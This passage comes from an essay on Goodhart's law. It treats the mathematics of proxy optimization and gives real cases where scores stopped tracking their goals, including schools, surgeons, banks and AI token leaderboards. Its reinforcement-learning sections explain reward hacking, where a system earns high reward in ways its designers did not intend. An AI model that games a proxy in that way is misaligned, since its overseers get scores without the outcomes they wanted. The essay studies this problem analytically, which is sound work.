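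In the second, more troubling case, kindness follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and errors tend to be largest where kindness is lowest. With the simplest settings, the chance that a person's error exceeds x is 1/x^(b−1), where b now sets how quickly the tail thins. The average kindness of people whose errors exceed x is given by the same formula. If b = 3, people with errors above 10 have an average kindness of 0.01, a hundredth of the population's. When the score threshold is high enough, almost everyone above it has a large error, so their average kindness falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

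Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise that, counterintuitively, kindness then falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This holds for a given score, but scores that high are also rarer when the tail is lighter. Since the two expressions above are equal, the 1 per cent of people with the largest errors have an average kindness of 0.01 whatever b is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed an extreme case. At every value of the goal, the error averages zero and has the same variance, so checking averages and variances would not reveal a problem. But the error has a heavier tail when the goal's value is lower, so strict enough selection for high scores makes the goal's average value arbitrarily low.

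### Which tails real scores have

A scorer most needs to know how her own errors are distributed, and none of these theorems establishes that. Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence in two publicly available reward models. One model's scores for 30,000 random strings of text looked roughly normal, as did the other's scores for 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The evidence from the second model's scores for random strings was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the scores are consistent with light-tailed errors. But they say that errors and true value are probably not independent in practice, and most of their reassuring results require independence.

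Nobody can infer the distribution of errors from the observed scores alone, because a light-tailed score can hide heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think this would be unusual, while El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest it may well happen. Suppose a kindness score runs from 0 to 100, so it can't have a heavy tail, and a charming man who ruins several people's lives scores 95. The harm he does has no comparable limit, so the gap between his score and his real worth can be enormous. In such cases the upper tail of the error is the lower tail of the goal, and it depends on how much harm a person can do, which the scores don't measure.

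Optimizing may also create heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the program has already shown. The measure underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the goal correlated at .8, yet the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version for the goal scored 56,539. They don't consider such a simple model compelling evidence, but it shows how feedback can lead a measure to select a poor option even when it correlates well with the goal.

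Testing a score before using it would catch only some of these problems. In the population that was half kind, the decline was already visible in the top 8 per cent, so a trial with a few hundred people whose kindness was known could have revealed it. Where the decline starts at one in four million, the score would look excellent in a trial with thousands of people. And if a prize changed how people behave, the errors could have heavier tails than they had in the trial.

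## What happens to whatever the score leaves out?

The kindness score does not record whether Ben's friend still has his savings at the end of the month. The savings are an *omitted feature*, something that matters to the target value but does not enter the proxy. Random errors can favour either the right person or the wrong one, but omissions have a more predictable effect. Time and money spent on an omitted feature earn no points, so anyone trying to raise the score has a reason to spend them elsewhere.

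Eliezer Yudkowsky takes an extreme position on omissions. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that unless the goals that shape the distant future inherit human values in reliable detail, that future "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind seeks the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

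He claims that more than one omission would be ruinous, but not that every omission would be. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities he would put at the top of such a list.

Whether one omission can do so much damage depends on how the parts of a value combine. If a future's worth is the sum of five equal parts, losing one leaves 80 per cent, but if it is their product, losing one leaves nothing. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive to the extent that novelty, truth and experience seem to multiply the worth of everything else, but they are thought experiments that people can disagree about. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in the comments that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still rejected the conclusion. Another reader in the same LessWrong discussion, headed *What is human morals and metamorals?*, said that single critical values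 may or may not exist. A third agreed that relentless pursuit of an imprecise goal would probably make the universe dull, but thought this could happen only if one agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over all others.

### Paying for part of a job

Economists reached a more modest conclusion about omissions by studying pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives.

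Suppose a teacher willingly works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them between drilling pupils for tests and encouraging their curiosity. The school wants both but can measure only test results. If it offers even a small bonus for better results, an hour of drilling pays slightly more than an hour spent on curiosity, so she moves all 40 hours to drilling. The bonus may also persuade her to work five extra hours, in which case the school gets 45 hours of drilling and no time spent encouraging curiosity.

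To keep the teacher working on both test results and curiosity, the school would have to pay equally for an extra hour of either. The school can't measure curiosity, so it can't pay for it, and it should therefore pay nothing extra for test results, even if the test perfectly measures what it tests. If the teacher enjoys encouraging curiosity, a small bonus moves only some of her hours toward test results, and the school may do best with a weak incentive rather than none. Holmstrom later gave similar advice in a lecture that MIT Sloan reported. Using teachers paid by test scores as an example, he said that weaker incentives discourage employees from concentrating on whatever is easiest to measure.

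Prendergast (1999) gives the example of a baseball player with a bonus for home runs, who may try to hit them even when another play would help the team more. This problem arises because employers often can't base contracts on a full assessment of what a worker contributes at every moment.

### Why omitted features fall to the floor

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out how far an attribute can fall when a score leaves it out. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but each uses up some of a shared budget and has a floor below which it can't go. The person gives a machine a proxy score that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise that score.

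If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed budget to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy had not yet reached its maximum.

This happens even if the machine places no negative value on the omitted attributes, as long as they compete with the measured ones for resources. Neth points out that the proof also never uses the assumption that the person values the attributes in the proxy. If she cares only about learning and uses test scores as the proxy because the two usually rise together, the proof still applies, and learning falls to its minimum. This is one way a correlation can disappear under optimization.

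But competition is a strong assumption. In the model, extra sleep for a teacher always uses up resources that could have raised test scores. In a real school, a teacher who gets no sleep will probably produce worse results, so a school that cares only about results still has a reason to let her sleep.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the four attributes' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

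Suppose the floors are zero and the system starts with 2 units each of revenue and quality, 6 each of diversity and well-being, and some spare attention. Once it has used up the spare attention, any further gain in revenue or quality has to come out of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
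| No spare attention left | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best true total | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimization | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Back to the original total | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Overoptimization, the stage at which raising the proxy lowers the target value, begins when all four attributes reach 5. The loss is especially steep at the end, where gaining the last 0.14 points of the proxy lowers the target value by almost 1.9 units.

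To explain this pattern, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much value an extra unit of the budget adds when given to that attribute. In this example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. At the start, it is 0.25 for revenue and 0.08 for diversity, so moving attention from diversity to revenue increases total value. When revenue is at 7 and diversity at 1, the sensitivities are 0.07 and 0.5, so each unit of attention moved this way loses seven times as much value as it gains. The proxy rises in both cases because it doesn't include diversity.

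### How much can be lost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be unlimited. They consider all the states of the world that fit the budget and are worth at least some amount u, ignoring the floors. Their condition is that this set is compact for every u, meaning that it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. A machine that kept going in any direction would therefore eventually exceed the budget or bring the value below u.

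If the compactness condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of value u, however low, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that the machine will end up at u or below. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among all those worth at least u. From there, the machine can lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise a measured one, which gives a higher score than any state worth at least u. A machine that maximises the proxy must therefore end up somewhere worth less than u. Conversely, without compactness, some incomplete proxy allows the machine to keep improving its score without staying below u.

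The recommendation example can't show an unlimited loss, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it meets the theorem's conditions. Attention use depends on squared values, so reducing diversity from −1 to −2 would use up attention instead of freeing it. Diversity would therefore stop at zero even if its minimum allowed value were far lower, and the true total would never fall below 14.1.

Neth's example works better. Suppose the world contains x units of happiness and y units of beauty, its value is x + y, and the budget is:

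2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best possible state has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total value of 6.64. If someone maximises happiness alone and the floor for beauty is zero, the world ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Lowering the floor to −10 raises happiness by 0.07 units, to 4.32, but reduces beauty by 10 units, to −10, for a total value of about −5.7.

With the floor at zero, however, maximising happiness may still be an improvement. A world that starts at (3, 3) is worth 6, so ending at 4.25 is a loss. One that starts at (2, 2) is worth 4, so it gains 0.25. Compactness holds in both cases. Neth therefore objects that the theorem only shows what would happen if the floors were low enough, not whether a proxy will actually do harm.

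His second objection is that compactness rules out any value that has a lower limit. If nothing can be worth less than zero, then every state that fits the budget is worth at least zero, and these states stretch to infinity because the condition ignores the floors. For example, measuring value by 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1, ranks every state exactly as x + y does. Maximising happiness alone still leads to the same poor result, but compactness now fails. Compactness therefore can't be what makes proxies fail, because it can change when the values are relabelled without being reordered.

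Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every best feasible state, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one omitted feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the present.

Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy never gives the best result. It holds from both starting points in the example because the best state includes beauty. Actual Balance is more useful because it implies that maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. It holds at (3, 3), where even the best state without beauty would be worse than the current one, but not at (2, 2).

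Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, not exact values for them. A university department that rewards publications could check it by asking whether any number of papers would make up for their having no significance. If no number would, and its papers have some significance now, then maximising publications will eventually harm its research. But if the department publishes almost nothing worth reading today, counting papers may still help.

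Neth also uses the gap between the two results to ask when measuring everything is worthwhile. In the example, maximising happiness alone gives a true value of 4.25 and maximising the true value gives 6.64, so it would be worth sacrificing up to about 2.4 units to include beauty. Starting at (3, 3), doing nothing would also beat maximising happiness alone, by 1.75 units.

Both theorems about floors establish what eventually happens, but not how soon. A school might improve for twenty years under an incomplete measure before the losses outweighed the gains, or it might start to decline in the first term. Neth accepts this limit and notes that his model also leaves out uncertainty and other agents' strategies. Neth, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, also considers remedies, such as revising the proxy as conditions change.

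### All or nothing

A feature can fall to its floor even when the score includes it. Suppose Ben has ten hours a week to divide between x hours of favours for a sick neighbour and y hours of keeping her company, so x + y = 10. If the score gives 1.01 points for an hour of favours and 1 point for an hour of company, it equals:

1.01x + 1 × (10 − x) = 10 + 0.01x

This score is highest when x = 10, so Ben gets the most points by spending all his time on favours. If the weight on favours is 0.99 instead, the score is 10 − 0.01x, and he gets the most points by spending all his time on company. Lowering one weight by 0.02 therefore moves all ten hours from favours to company. If the weights are equal, every division of his time scores the same, so he can't use the score to choose between them.

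Now suppose the neighbour needs both, and the good Ben does is x times y. Five hours of each does 25 units of good, while ten hours of only one does none. Getting the weights almost right then doesn't help, because the neighbour loses all the favours whether the weight is 0.99 or zero.

The all-or-nothing result depends on the score and the limit on Ben's time both being linear, so that each keeps the same trade-off rate however he divides his hours. Suppose instead that each kind of help became harder to add as he did more of it, so that the limit was x² + y² = 100, where x is favours and y is company. With weights of 1.01 and 1, he would then score highest with 7.11 units of favours and 7.04 of company. A curved score has a similar effect. If Ben has ten hours and his score is 1.01 times the logarithm of x plus the logarithm of y, he scores highest with 5.02 hours of favours and 4.98 of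 company.

People rarely pursue a score to such an extreme, because they get bored, care about other things or don't know the exact weights. A program that maximises the score has none of these limits unless someone builds one in.

### Proxies that nobody can exploit

In *reinforcement learning*, programmers train a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions. *Reward hacking* occurs when the system earns a high reward by behaving in ways its programmers didn't want.

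In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. If they are unhackable, a change of policy that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 unit to the owner. If the robot gets 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, provided the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. If it gets points only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

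Whether equal points for all three rooms are safe also depends on what the rooms are really worth. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, equal points are safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, equal points are unsafe, because the robot would score more for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rough guide that omitting details is safe if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains.

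Even the safe examples fail if the robot can act at random. Under the first proxy, which omits only the kitchen, a robot that always cleans just the attic gets 1 point and does 1 unit of good. A robot that cleans the whole house 40 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing gets 0.8 points and does 1.2 units of good on average. The two robots therefore rank in opposite orders under the proxy and the true reward.

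The same trick works in almost every case. Cleaning only the attic is worth as much as a 50 per cent chance of cleaning the whole house under the proxy, but only as much as a 33 per cent chance under the true reward. A policy with a chance between 33 and 50 per cent of cleaning the whole house therefore scores lower on the proxy than cleaning only the attic, but does more good. The trick fails only if the two percentages match for every policy, in which case the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically.

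Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for robots whose policies choose actions at random at each step. If all such policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. The same is true if only nearly optimal policies are allowed, or only policies with almost no randomness. For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and doesn't give every policy the same score, though it may be hard to find.

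If a designer rewards a robot only for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, but the true reward also covers everything else people care about, the dishwashing reward is hackable.

This is weaker than it sounds, because the definition is very strict. It counts every pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, even pairs that no training process would ever reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that might solve climate change instead of washing dishes. That policy would score badly on dishes and do enormous good, so it makes the proxy hackable, but nobody needs to worry about it. They say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked, and they suggest that later work should count only disagreements that are large or likely to arise.

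Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) use a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares with the strict one. The looser definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the policy in use before optimization. Such a proxy is hackable if maximizing it gives a worse true result than the reference policy. This resembles Neth's comparison with the present. A proxy that misses the best outcome but improves on current practice is hackable under the strict definition but not under the looser one.

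### Where the path turns

The strict definition determines whether a decline is possible but not when it begins. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the timing geometrically. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum in which the indicators are how often the system takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less, and the weights are the rewards. The combinations of frequencies that a system can achieve form a solid with flat faces.

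Suppose Ben can spend up to ten hours a week on favours and company. His score gives 2 points for an hour of favours and 1 for an hour of company, but an hour of company is really worth 2 and an hour of favours 1. He starts with two hours of each and always adjusts his hours in the direction that raises the score fastest.

| Stage | Hours of favours | Hours of company | Score | Real worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
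| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| No free hours left | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Highest possible score | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At first he adds two hours of favours for every hour of company, and both the score and the real worth rise. Once he has used all ten hours, he can raise the score further only by giving up company for favours, which lowers the real worth. The weights were wrong from the start, but they did no visible harm until he had to trade one for the other.

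Karwowski and colleagues measure how wrong the score's weights are by drawing them and the true weights as two arrows and taking the angle between them, which is about 37 degrees here. If the angle is below 90 degrees and the first step doesn't start at a wall, that step always raises the true reward. Each later wall can turn the path further from the direction that raises the true reward, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

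They use this to work out when to stop. Suppose someone knows that the true weights are within an angle θ of the proxy's weights. If the path now runs at an angle φ to the proxy's weights, it might run at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true ones. The true reward is certain to rise only if this total is below 90 degrees. That gives the following rule:

stop when (gain in proxy per unit of distance) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's weights)

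Ben's path along the wall is at about 72 degrees to the score's weights. Adding 37 degrees gives 109, which is more than 90, so he should stop at six hours of favours and four of company. The rule gives the same result, because continuing would gain him 0.71 points per unit of distance, which is below the threshold of 1.34.

Stopping can also leave Ben with less than he could have had. Suppose an hour of favours is really worth 3 units and an hour of company is worth 2. These weights are only about 7 degrees from the score's, but Ben knows only that the angle is no more than 37 degrees, so he stops at a worth of 26. Continuing to ten hours of favours would have raised the worth to 30. He could safely have continued if he had known that the angle was below about 18 degrees.

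Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and mixed them to create proxies at different distances from the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often scores designed by people fail. Proxies close to the true reward failed less often, as expected from the geometry.

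The stopping rule prevented the decline in every case, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. Most runs had no decline to prevent, so the rule often reduced the reward without any benefit. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

The rule also requires an upper limit on the angle. If the limit is too low, the worst result can be as bad as with no rule. One suggestion is to estimate the limit using a more expensive but trustworthy measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement.

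## Where have measures stopped tracking what they were meant to measure?

Karwowski and colleagues could see exactly when their simulated systems began to do harm because they had written the true reward themselves. Schools and hospitals don't have that advantage. When a score rises, the target value may have risen too, or the score may have stopped tracking it. To find out which, someone needs a second measure of that value that nobody has a reason to raise. In most of the best-documented failures, a researcher or regulator had such a measure.

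### Test scores in American schools

American states test pupils in reading and mathematics, and since the 1980s they have increasingly used the results to judge schools. The federal government also runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils in each state and carries no rewards or penalties for their schools. If pupils become better readers, their scores on both tests should rise.

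Kentucky's state test scores stopped tracking students' reading ability in the early 1990s. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, told Education Week (2008) that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). He called the state gains "bogus". He and Sheila Barron had earlier estimated them at about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is enormous for two years. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that teachers attributed the first gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

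A test samples a small part of a subject, and people use the results to judge how well students know the rest. If the same kinds of question come up every year, teachers can, without breaking any rule, spend more time on those and less on everything else. Scores can then rise faster than students' knowledge of the whole subject.

An experiment that Koretz and three colleagues published in 1991 showed that pupils in one school district had become better at whichever mathematics test the district was using. When the district replaced a test it had used for several years with a competing one, scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to some pupils, who scored about half a year lower than earlier pupils had when teachers were preparing them for it.

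Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that there is little evidence that high stakes inflate scores. He complains that much of it comes from this one experiment, in which the researchers named neither the district nor the tests. He also thinks researchers have neglected cheating by educators. The complaint about secrecy is fair, but comparisons with NAEP don't depend on that district. In Texas, minority students made large gains on the state test in the 1990s and much smaller ones on NAEP. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* also draws on three other tests that RAND gave to students in 20 elementary schools, and raises serious doubts about the state's gains.

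*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), a more recent comparison, covers most of the country. It compares how much each state's average score changed over two years on its own test and on NAEP, between 2009 and 2024. The state tests showed about 0.05 standard deviations more progress every two years. That gap is far smaller than Kentucky's, but it would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation over a decade. An earlier study of 26 states found a gap of 0.08 between 2003 and 2005. Teaching to the test is one explanation, but pupils may also have learned material that the state tests cover and NAEP doesn't.

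The state scores remain useful despite this bias. States test nearly every pupil, so their averages are more precise than those from NAEP's samples. In some cases, reardon and colleagues calculate, a corrected estimate from the state test alone predicts the true change on NAEP better than the observed NAEP result does.

The pressure on schools also produced some real gains. In a 2011 paper, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob studied No Child Left Behind, the 2001 law that made every state test its pupils and intervene in schools that didn't improve enough. They used scores from NAEP, a test schools had no reason to coach for, to compare states that already had similar policies with states that didn't. The law raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations by 2007, but they found no improvement in reading.

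So the same policy can inflate a score and produce some real learning. Nobody can tell how much of the gain is real by looking at the score or at how well the test worked beforehand. According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), Koretz has shown convincingly that evidence of validity gathered when little depends on a test can't justify using it to hold schools to account.

### Altered answers in Chicago

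Phelps is right that some educators cheat. Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated in *Rotten Apples* that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on the city's standard test from 1993 to 2000.

They looked for two signs. The first was a large gain followed by a small gain or a loss, because pupils don't keep what they never learned. They ranked each class's average gain among all classes in the same subject, grade and year, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and calculated:

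fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class whose gain is in the middle both years scores 0.5, and one that goes from the highest gain to the lowest scores 2. The second sign was a strange pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from half the class, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In ordinary classes the two signs are almost unrelated, so few classes should show both by chance. The actual number was well above that, and the excess gave the estimate.

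In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method. It retested more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that made cheating impossible. The table shows the average gain since the previous spring, in the test's units.

| Classrooms | Reading, original test | Reading, retest | Maths, original test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
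| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains only | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All classrooms in the city | 14.3 | not tested | 16.9 | not tested |

Classes whose teachers were suspected of cheating lost more than half of their reading gain within weeks. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answer patterns kept nearly all of them, so some high scores did reflect real learning.

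Jacob and Levitt's method for detecting cheating by teachers adds up indicators, and it worked well partly because no teacher knew about it. But it missed many cases. They tested the simplest form of cheating by changing six answers to correct ones for half the pupils in a class, and the method caught this less than 60 per cent of the time.

Cheating increased with the stakes. From 1996 Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and soon afterwards began holding back pupils who failed to reach a minimum score. In classrooms that had been scoring well below average, the two policies together raised the rate of suspected cheating on each test by about one percentage point, from an average of 1.1 per cent. The rate didn't rise in higher-scoring classrooms, where few pupils or schools were at risk. The increase came even though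 the city didn't close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

A surgeon can lower her death rate without falsifying any records by turning away sicker patients. Suppose she operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 1 per cent die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10 per cent die. Her death rate is 2.8 per cent. If she turns away half of the sicker patients, it falls to 2 per cent. But if 15 per cent of those she turned away die without the operation, the expected number of deaths among the original 100 patients rises from 2.8 to 3.3.

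New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, when Pennsylvania began publishing both. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but only as far as their records allowed. The records may show only that two patients have diabetes, when the surgeon knows that one has a much worse case. In one survey, 63 per cent of the cardiac surgeons who responded said they accepted only healthier patients because of the published death rates.

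Early studies found that deaths after bypass surgery fell considerably in New York. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *Is More Information Better?* that these studies had counted only patients who had the operation. The researchers instead counted every Medicare patient over 65 hospitalised with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery, so hospitals' choices about whom to operate on couldn't affect who was counted. They then compared changes in these patients' treatment and health in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states over the same period.

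After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to those elsewhere. Their level of illness, measured by what hospitals had spent on them in the year before surgery, fell by about 4 to 5 per cent. Heart attack patients in general showed no such fall. The number of bypass operations rose, but only for patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Patients who had been in hospital, and were therefore probably sicker, also became less likely to get angioplasty, the main alternative to a bypass. Their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points; the rate among all heart attack patients was about 9 per cent.

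Meanwhile the published measure improved. Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point among patients who had a bypass, as the earlier studies had found. But deaths among all heart attack patients may have risen by almost half a point, though this result was on the edge of statistical significance.

The report cards also did some good. Sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that on balance patients were worse off and care cost more. They limit this conclusion to the short run, because they had at most four years of data and weak surgeons might later give up the operation while others improved. They suggest that states could report on everyone with an illness rather than everyone who has a particular operation, which would leave surgeons less room to choose their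 patients.

### Accounts, class sizes and tokens

Wells Fargo wanted customers to rely on it for all their financial needs. It measured this by the number of products each household held, used the slogan "eight is great" for years, and set sales targets for its branches. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published an order that described how employees trying to meet those targets had opened accounts without asking customers, moved customers' money into them to make them look active, and made up email addresses to enrol people in online banking.

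Wells Fargo's own analysis of May 2011 to July 2015 found that employees may have opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards without customers' authorisation. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts incurred fees, totalling roughly $2 million, or an average of $1.30 for each suspect deposit account. Most of the extra accounts were therefore worthless even to the bank. It dismissed about 5,300 employees, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

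An organisation can also misreport its figures without anyone planning to deceive. U.S. News & World Report ranks American universities by a weighted sum, and Columbia University tied for second in the ranking published in 2021. Universities supplied their own data on class size, which counted for 8 per cent of the total, and on spending per student, which counted for 10 per cent. Columbia reported that 82.5 per cent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. In early 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia, used the university's public course directory to estimate the share at between 63 and 67 per cent. He also noticed that Columbia claimed to spend more on instruction than Harvard, Yale and Princeton together, apparently because it included the cost of treating patients at its medical centre.

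In September 2022 Columbia put its share of small classes at 57.2 per cent and blamed its earlier figure on outdated or incorrect methods. U.S. News ranked it 18th that month. The drop in rank doesn't cleanly measure the exaggeration, because Columbia had not submitted new data and the magazine had to fill gaps from other sources. Better weights wouldn't have helped. Small classes plausibly do make a university better, but the formula rewarded the share Columbia reported, which nobody outside the university had checked.

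In 2026 the same thing happened to a measure of employees' AI use. AI models process text in tokens, pieces of about four characters each, and some technology companies started to treat heavy token use as a sign of a productive engineer. An employee at Meta built an internal leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", that ranked the top 250 users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". The original report by The Information, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, described the contest as a new form of conspicuous consumption. Staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, some left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard soon came down, Fortune (2026) reported in April.

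In May, the Financial Times found that Amazon staff were similarly running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb company leaderboards (cited in Fortune, 2026). Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week and had begun tracking token use on the leaderboards. The company said the figures didn't affect performance reviews, but one employee quoted in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* said, "Managers are looking at it."

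Token use is an especially poor proxy because it measures a task's cost rather than its results, and anyone can increase it at no personal expense. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that by late October Amazon was warning its engineers that targeting token use could raise costs without improving results. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* says AI would still be central to their work, but usage was no longer supposed to be the goal.

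The evidence here is weaker than for Chicago or New York. It consists mostly of what anonymous employees told reporters. Nobody has published a count of wasted tokens or compared the leaderboards with an independent measure of good work.

### Citations

A measure can stop tracking what it was meant to measure for reasons other than gaming, and the h-index is an example. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005, and universities and funders have used it in hiring, promotion and grants.

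Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, ranked the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of four fields by h-index and by scientific awards, such as Nobel Prizes and membership of national academies. For physicists, the correlation between the two rankings stayed between .33 and .36 from 1990 to 2010 but had fallen to .00 by 2019.

Large physics experiments now list thousands of people as authors of every paper, and each author gets full credit for every citation. Among highly cited physicists, the average number of co-authors per paper rose from 78 in 1994 to 952 in 2019. A physicist who joins a big collaboration can soon have a higher h-index than one who wins a Nobel Prize for work with two colleagues.

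Dividing each paper's citations equally among its authors largely repairs the h-index. If a paper has 500 authors and 1,000 citations, each author is credited with two citations. Averaged over all four fields and two databases, the correlation between the ordinary h-index and awards fell from .27 in 1989 to .16 in 2019, while the correlation for the divided version rose from .28 to .32.

The h-index's weakening link to scientific awards looks more like the British money supply case than the Wells Fargo one. Physicists form enormous collaborations because they need enormous detectors, and Koltun and Hafner don't claim that anyone joined one to raise an index. The largest collaborations don't fully explain the decline, which remains when the researchers exclude everyone who averages more than 100 co-authors. Other citation counts also became less informative, though none fell as sharply as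 the h-index. Some scientists may well share authorship more freely because it benefits them, but these data can't show how many. Awards are also an imperfect standard, because committees prefer some kinds of work and often take decades to recognise it.

### Rats, cobras and nails

Popular accounts of Goodhart's law usually rely on neater stories. Not all of these are historical, but the one about rats in Hanoi is. The historian Michael Vann told it from colonial records in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003). The French had built sewers under their part of the city, and rats flourished in them. In 1902 the administration, afraid of plague, offered the public one cent for every rat's tail. Officials then began to see live rats without tails. People were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go, presumably so they would breed, and inspectors found farms on the edge of the city where people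 raised rats for the bounty.

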